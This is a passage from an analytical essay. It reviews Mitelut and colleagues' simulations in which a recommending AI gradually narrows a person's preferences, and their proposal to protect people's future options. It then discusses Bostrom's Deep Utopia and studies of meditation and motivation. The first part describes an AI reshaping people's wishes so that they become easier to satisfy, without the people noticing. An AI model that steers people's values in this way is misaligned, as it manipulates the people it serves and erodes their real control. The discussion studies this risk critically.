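Mitelut and colleagues begin with the difference between feeling in control and being in control. The feeling seems to come partly from a match between what people expect an action to do and what they then observe. People can't tell from this feeling where their aims came from, so someone else may change those aims without disturbing the feeling. An AI that tries to recommend actions people will approve of can either find better actions or make people's wishes simpler and easier to predict. Mitelut and colleagues think changing people's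 wishes will often be easier, and that people may not notice it happening.

They illustrate this with simulations. In the simplest one, a person chooses at random among four actions that are equally good on average:

| Chance of success | Reward for success | Share of the time the AI rates it best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 25% | 4 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 18% |

The AI watches and keeps a running estimate of each action's value, moving it a tenth of the way towards each new result. A single success with the riskiest action raises its estimate from near 0 to about 10, and the estimate takes 22 failures to fall back below 1. So the AI ranks some actions above others although the person has no preference, and the ranking changes with luck. An AI that averaged all the results would eventually value the four actions almost equally.

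In the other simulations, the person's values also changed over 10,000 steps. When only random outside influences affected them, the person went on choosing all four actions about equally often. When an AI also recommended whichever action it estimated the person valued most, each recommendation slightly raised that action's value. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ended up choosing a single action almost all the time.

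Such a small nudge can matter because it always pushes in the same direction. For example, 10,000 random pushes of size 1, up or down, mostly cancel out and typically leave a total of about 100, while 10,000 nudges of 0.005 in one direction add up to 50. An AI that knew only the person's starting values still narrowed the choices, though less. A hard limit on how far the AI could change a value preserved more choices.

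The result follows largely from the simulation's assumption that recommending an action makes people value it more. If people instead got bored with what the AI recommended, their choices might stay varied. The simulated person also earned more reward with the AI than without it. A musician who gives up three hobbies to practise the violin also narrows her choices, but few people would say she has lost control. Control seems to depend on whether she could change her mind and whether someone else's interests drove the change.

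Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to protect people's future options as a separate aim. They value each of a person's goals by how much it would contribute to well-being and whether the person can achieve it, then add up the values. A large gain in one goal could then outweigh the loss of another, so they multiply the new value of any goal whose value has fallen by a penalty factor. But this doesn't work for a goal that disappears, because its new value is zero whatever the factor. Suppose a person has two goals worth 3 each, and an action raises one to 7 and destroys the other. The total goes from 6 to 7 with or without the factor. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the loss would prevent this.

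They also raise objections to their proposal. Predicting how an action will affect everyone's options may be impossible to compute, so they suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. They also consider the objection that giving up freedom for safety is normal, as people do when they live under laws. They reply that it is unclear who could make that decision for everyone, and that handing over nearly all control to a technology that keeps changing might never be safe.

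A further objection is that most people want to keep control of their lives, so an AI that took that control away would not be serving their intentions. Mitelut and colleagues doubt that AI systems will respect a wish that nobody has stated or measured. This is a fair criticism of systems trained on approval of individual answers, but a weaker one of a system that asks people how they want it to influence them and acts on what they say.

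### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what people would do if technology solved all their practical problems. Machines would do all the paid work, but he thinks people could also lose their reasons for much of what they do in their free time, because it too serves a practical purpose. Few would go running for their health if a pill had the same effect, and parents might wonder whether to read to a child if a robot did it better.

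Bostrom argues that much of value would survive: pleasure, rich experience, and activities people do for their own sake. People could also give themselves artificial purposes. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but refuses to carry it there by hand. The aim makes no sense without that rule, so the constraint helps create what the golfer is pursuing. Other purposes could come from ties to people and traditions, as when a friend wants a song from you and not from a machine.

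A constraint that people choose may bind them less firmly than one they can't escape. A climber who can always call a rescue helicopter may find it hard to care about the route in the way a climber without one does. Bostrom also considers technology that could alter people's minds directly, so that nobody need ever feel bored. People would then lose boredom as a sign that their lives lacked something. They might be content doing very little, and whether that would be a loss depends on whether activity matters apart from how people feel about it.

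### Meditation

That contented person resembles the over-relaxed meditator in Tyre's conjecture. There is little direct evidence that meditation has this effect. Andrew Hafenbrack and Kathleen Vohs reported experiments in 2018 in which a short mindfulness session made people less motivated to do ordinary tasks. The participants did the tasks just as well, perhaps because they were also less distracted by their worries. Because the experiments tested single sessions, they are weak evidence about the effects of years of practice.

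Jared Lindahl, Willoughby Britton and colleagues interviewed about 60 Western Buddhist meditators for a 2017 study of difficult experiences. Some described losing motivation or interest in their former goals, and some no longer felt that they were the ones acting. The researchers had looked for people with such experiences, so the interviews show that these changes happen but not how often. A person could also lose the feeling of being in control without losing actual control, or the reverse.

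A better test would follow people through years of meditation, compare their behavior with that of similar people who don't meditate, and record how they respond when something goes wrong. A meditator who wants little but gets up at once to help a sick friend is like the dormant robot that still cleans up spilled flour. One who notices that the friend is ill and cares, but keeps meditating, is closer to Laplane's patients.
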